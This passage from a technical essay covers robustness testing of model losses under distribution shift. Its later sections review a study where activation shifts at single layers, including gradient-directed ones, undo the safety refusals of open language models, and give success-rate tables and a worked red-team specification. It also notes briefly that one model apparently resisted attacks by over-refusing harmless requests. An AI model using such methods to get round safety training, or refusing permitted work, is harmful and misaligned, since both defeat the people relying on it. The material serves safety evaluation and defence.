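The paper's example is a shop that must decide how much stock to order. Using half the chi-squared divergence and a radius of 0.114, sensitivity fell from 211 to 190 and expected profit fell from 13.2 to 10.3. (The paper reports the fall in sensitivity as 7.7%, but it is 10%.) Each unit of sensitivity removed therefore cost 0.14 of expected profit on average. The last unit should have cost about $\sqrt{0.114}$, or 0.34, because a small-radius robust solution minimises the average loss plus $\sqrt\rho\,S$. The radius can therefore be set by deciding the most expected profit worth giving up to remove one unit of sensitivity, then squaring that amount.

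Gotoh and colleagues object to fixed confidence levels because a level like 95% is chosen without regard to the loss. They also object to cross-validation because it measures only average performance and so tends to select too little robustness. Both criticisms seem fair when the concern is a changed distribution. But their own measure can miss rare failures, since a one-in-a-million failure has a standard deviation of only 0.001 and barely affects the curve. Plotting the full worst case at the radii under consideration is better for such failures.

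The modeller has to choose the divergence before setting the radius. In the same example, the ordinary solution orders 24 units. A chi-squared ball of radius 1.7 raises the order to 44, while a set that only caps the likelihood ratio at 1.45 lowers it to 18.

### When reweighting runs out of samples

At larger radii the worst case may be well defined but impossible to estimate from the samples available. Recall that after a mean shift of length $m$, reweighting $n$ samples leaves an effective sample size of about $ne^{-m^2}$. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a second count, which divides $n$ by the exponential of the weights' KL divergence from equal weights. For a mean shift this gives about $ne^{-m^2/2}$. With 10,000 samples:

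| Shift $m$ | Effective samples, from the variance | Effective samples, from KL | Samples beyond the shifted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,679 | 6,065 | 1,587 |
| 2 | 183 | 1,353 | 228 |
| 3 | 1 | 111 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 3 | 0.3 |

The problem arises because half of the adversary's distribution lies beyond the shifted mean, where only about 14 of the 10,000 samples fall at $m=3$ (last column).

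Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of samples needed is roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, and that calculations based on the variance often give a far larger number than necessary. Their estimate has a wide margin, which depends on how much $\ln L$ fluctuates. At $m=3$ it is about 90 samples, give or take a factor of 20. The KL count is more useful when the adversary widens the distribution. Quadrupling the variance of one coordinate gives a KL divergence of only 0.81, so each effective sample takes about 2.2 real ones, even though the chi-squared divergence is infinite and suggests that reweighting is hopeless. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) makes the same point about rare events.

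Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging accuracy by the variance of the observed weights. At $m=4$, most batches contain no sample beyond the shifted mean and so miss the largest weights, which makes their estimated effective sample size much too high.

From about $m=3$, the adversary should therefore move the mean and draw fresh samples, evaluating the loss at $z+\delta$ with equal weights. Shifting the mean also helps with rare failures in the full KL ball. Suppose a model fails when a standard Gaussian $z$ exceeds 4.75, which happens once in a million draws. If the tester shifts the mean to 4.75, about half the draws fail, and weighting each failure by $p(z)/q(z)$ recovers the failure probability under $P$. With 10,000 draws the relative error is about 2%, whereas plain sampling would need nearly two billion draws to match this. The two-outcome formula then converts that probability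 into the worst case over the full ball. The shift must point towards the failure, because the test will miss failures in other directions.

### Errors in the covariance

A limit on $m$ allows only small shifts along low-variance directions, so the test barely covers them. The largest allowed shift along a direction with variance 0.01 is a tenth of that along a direction with variance 1, even if the first direction makes a model comply with harmful requests.

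If the covariance estimate is singular, the ellipsoid has no width in some directions, so the adversary cannot move along them at all. For example, the sample covariance of 1,000 activations from a layer with 4,096 units has zero variance in at least 3,097 directions. Software that replaces the missing inverse with a pseudo-inverse makes the opposite mistake. Movement in those directions then adds nothing to the measured distance, so the adversary can move along them without limit.

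With more samples than units, none of the estimated variances has to be zero, but the estimates are still distorted. Suppose all 4,096 true variances are 1 and the covariance is estimated from 10,000 activations. By a standard result on random matrices, the estimated variances will range from about 0.13 to 2.69. The ellipsoid should be a sphere, but it will be about 4.6 times as long in its longest direction as in its shortest. The inverse of the estimated covariance is also too large on average, so a shift with a true length of 2 will have a measured length of about 2.6.

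The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity:

$$\Sigma_a=(1-a)\hat\Sigma+a\,\bar v\,I,$$

where $\bar v$ is the average variance and $a$ is between 0 and 1. Every direction can then move at least $r\sqrt{a\bar v}$. With two variances of 1 and 0.01 and $a=0.1$, the smaller rises to 0.06, and the weak direction can move 2.4 times as far as before.

The drawback is that the ball no longer describes the estimated distribution. If 0.01 was the true variance, the longest shift now allowed in that direction at $m=1$ has a length of 2.4 when measured with that variance, and a KL divergence of 3 nats instead of 0.5. The adversary may therefore search among activations that never occur. One can choose $a$ by how well the resulting Gaussian fits held-out activations, but a good fit to ordinary data doesn't guarantee that harmful directions get enough room.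 Setting $a$ from the smallest movement that the test must allow addresses this problem directly. With either method, the projection, any added noise and the reported radius must all use the same $\Sigma_a$.

### Latent variables that are not Gaussian

The formula $\mathrm{KL}=m^2/2$ is exact if the modeller adds Gaussian noise to an activation, however the activations are distributed. It can fail when $P$ is the distribution of the activations across examples. ReLU outputs, for example, are never negative and are often exactly zero. Shifting them all down by any amount, however small, creates negative values, which have zero probability under $P$, so the KL divergence is infinite.

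Heavy tails have a milder effect. For a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, a shift of four standard deviations gives a KL divergence of 4.7 nats, compared with 8 for a Gaussian. Clusters are more misleading. If half the activations lie near −3 and half near 3, and each cluster has variance 1, the overall standard deviation is 3.2. A shift of $m=1$ then moves the lower cluster into the gap, where there are hardly any real activations, but a Gaussian fitted to both clusters would have its peak there.

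To check quickly whether the latent vectors are roughly Gaussian, the modeller can compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of held-out vectors from the mean. For a 512-dimensional Gaussian with a well-estimated covariance, this averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32. A much wider spread suggests heavy tails or clusters. The modeller can then fit a Gaussian to each cluster or go back to reweighting, which assumes no particular distribution.

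### A test procedure

A low worst-case loss can mean that the model is robust or that the adversary was weak. The following checks help distinguish the two.

1. **Verify the divergence.** Compute $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ for the shifts the adversary actually used, and add up the divergences if it perturbed several tokens independently. Re-estimate $\Sigma$ after training, because training can rescale the activations. For an adversary that only produces samples, the divergence is very hard to establish. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that no method valid for all distributions can guarantee, from $N$ samples, that a KL divergence exceeds about $\ln N$, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples. A small estimate is no proof of a small divergence either, since a sliver of probability where $P$ has none makes it infinite.
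2. **Strengthen the inner search.** Use more gradient steps, several random starts and different step sizes until the worst loss stops rising. The worst loss should never fall as the radius grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. If it does fall, the search is failing.
3. **Try covariance changes and mixtures.** At a KL radius of 2, the adversary can multiply the variance in one direction by 6.9 instead of shifting the mean by 2. It can also leave 95% of cases alone and shift the other 5% by 8.9, because the divergence of such a mixture is at most 5% of the shifted part's.
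4. **Probe other layers.** Training against shifts at one layer may leave the next one exposed. Each layer needs its own covariance.
5. **Attack the input.** Users of a language model normally control its prompt and not its activations, so the test should include jailbreaks and automated prompt searches that played no part in training.
6. **Measure refusals of harmless requests.** A model can resist attacks simply by refusing too much, as one WARDEN model probably did. The 40 harmless queries in that study are too few to detect smaller effects. Detecting a rise in refusals from 5% to 10% takes about 435 requests per model for an 80% chance of success.

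### Latent shifts in language models

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, carried out several of these checks on 12 open models. They took 100 harmful requests and added a vector to the activations of one layer before each token of the reply, repeating this for every layer. Their measure of local sensitivity is the negative log-likelihood of the model's original reply,

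$$-\sum_t\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the reply. It rises when the shift makes the original refusal less likely. Another language model judged whether the new replies were harmful.

Some shifts had a random direction, and others took their direction from the gradient of the loss on a harmful opening, such as "Here are steps to make a bomb". The "Instruct" models are the ones with safety training.

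| Model | Random shift, success at any layer | Random shift, most vulnerable layer | Gradient shift, most vulnerable layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 55% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89% | 45% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 69% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96% | 41% | 82% |

The first column is the least reliable. It counts a request as broken if the attack works at any of about 30 layers, and the judge agreed with human labels only 79% of the time. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of replies, independently at each layer, the column would show success on three quarters of requests even if no attack worked. The figures for single layers are more reliable but noisy. Three random seeds gave 42%, 56% and 65% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so part of the gradient attack's apparent advantage on that model comes from an unlucky seed.

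These shifts are large, although Gu and colleagues describe them as small. The method rescales each shift to have the same mean and standard deviation across its coordinates as the activation, so the two have the same length. If the 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B were independent with mean zero and equal variances, each shift would have a Mahalanobis length of about 64 and produce a KL divergence of about 2,000 nats per token. As printed, the gradient attack adds the gradient of the harmful opening's loss, but a short step in that direction would make the opening less likely. Either the sign is a misprint or the step is too long for the gradient to predict its effect. The study is good evidence that large disturbances inside a model can undo its refusals. It does not show how small a shift can be and still do this, because all the success rates come from shifts as long as the activation.

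Gu and colleagues tested, with mixed results, a defence that trains on randomly shifted activations at vulnerable layers and then averages the weights with the original model's. On attacks that had worked before, the success rate at the most vulnerable layer fell from 60% to 28% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 36% to 13% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 30% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The most vulnerable layer changed after training in all six models tested, which is a good reason to probe every layer again. Scores on mathematics and common-sense questions fell by at most five percentage points. The researchers did not measure refusals of harmless requests, so some of the improvement may come from models refusing more requests of every kind.

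Latent fragility also poorly predicts how easily a prompt can break a model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a short run of GCG, a prompt search method, succeeded on 14% of requests, while random latent shifts at any layer succeeded on 96%.

### A worked specification

Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model will keep refusing harmful requests when a new group of users changes the model's typical activations. The measurements below are invented, but a real test would need the same arithmetic.

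The team records the activations of a 4,096-unit layer at the last prompt token for 40,000 ordinary requests. The estimated variances average 0.04 and range from 0.0001 to 1. Shrinkage with $a=0.1$ raises the smallest to 0.0041 and lowers the largest to 0.904.

To set the radius, the team compares 10,000 requests from existing users with 10,000 from a pilot group. The squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means is 4.7, and random splits of the existing data give 0.7. Subtracting this leaves 4, so $m=2$ and the KL radius is 2 nats. The adversary can then shift activations by up to 1.9 in the most variable direction and 0.13 in the least variable one. Without shrinkage, the limit in the least variable direction would have been 0.02. The 2-nat figure is exact only if the activations are Gaussian, so the team also reports $m$.

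Reweighting would leave about 183 effective samples out of 10,000, so the adversary adds $\delta$ to the activations directly. It searches in whitened coordinates from 20 random starts, rescaling $\delta$ to length 2 after each step. The team finds the worst shifts on one set of harmful requests and measures them on 1,000 others, except that a shift made for a single prompt has to be found on the same prompt it is tested on.

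| Test | Size |
|---|---|
| One shift shared by all prompts | $m=2$ |
| A separate shift for each prompt | $m=2$ each |
| Wider spread along one direction | variance × 6.9 |
| Shift for 5% of prompts only | $m=8.9$ |
| Shared shift at every other layer | $m=2$, with that layer's covariance |
| Jailbreaks and automated prompt searches | no radius |
| Harmless requests, before and after any robust training | at least 435 per model |

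If the shared shift raises the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 6%, the standard error on the 6% is about 0.8 percentage points. The true worst-case rate could still be higher, because the search may have missed a more damaging shift.

The team can also use the jailbreak tests to check the radius. For each successful jailbreak, the team can measure the distance between its activation and that of the plain request. If most of these distances are much larger than 2, the radius fits the new users but is too small for attackers, and the team should repeat the latent tests with a larger radius.
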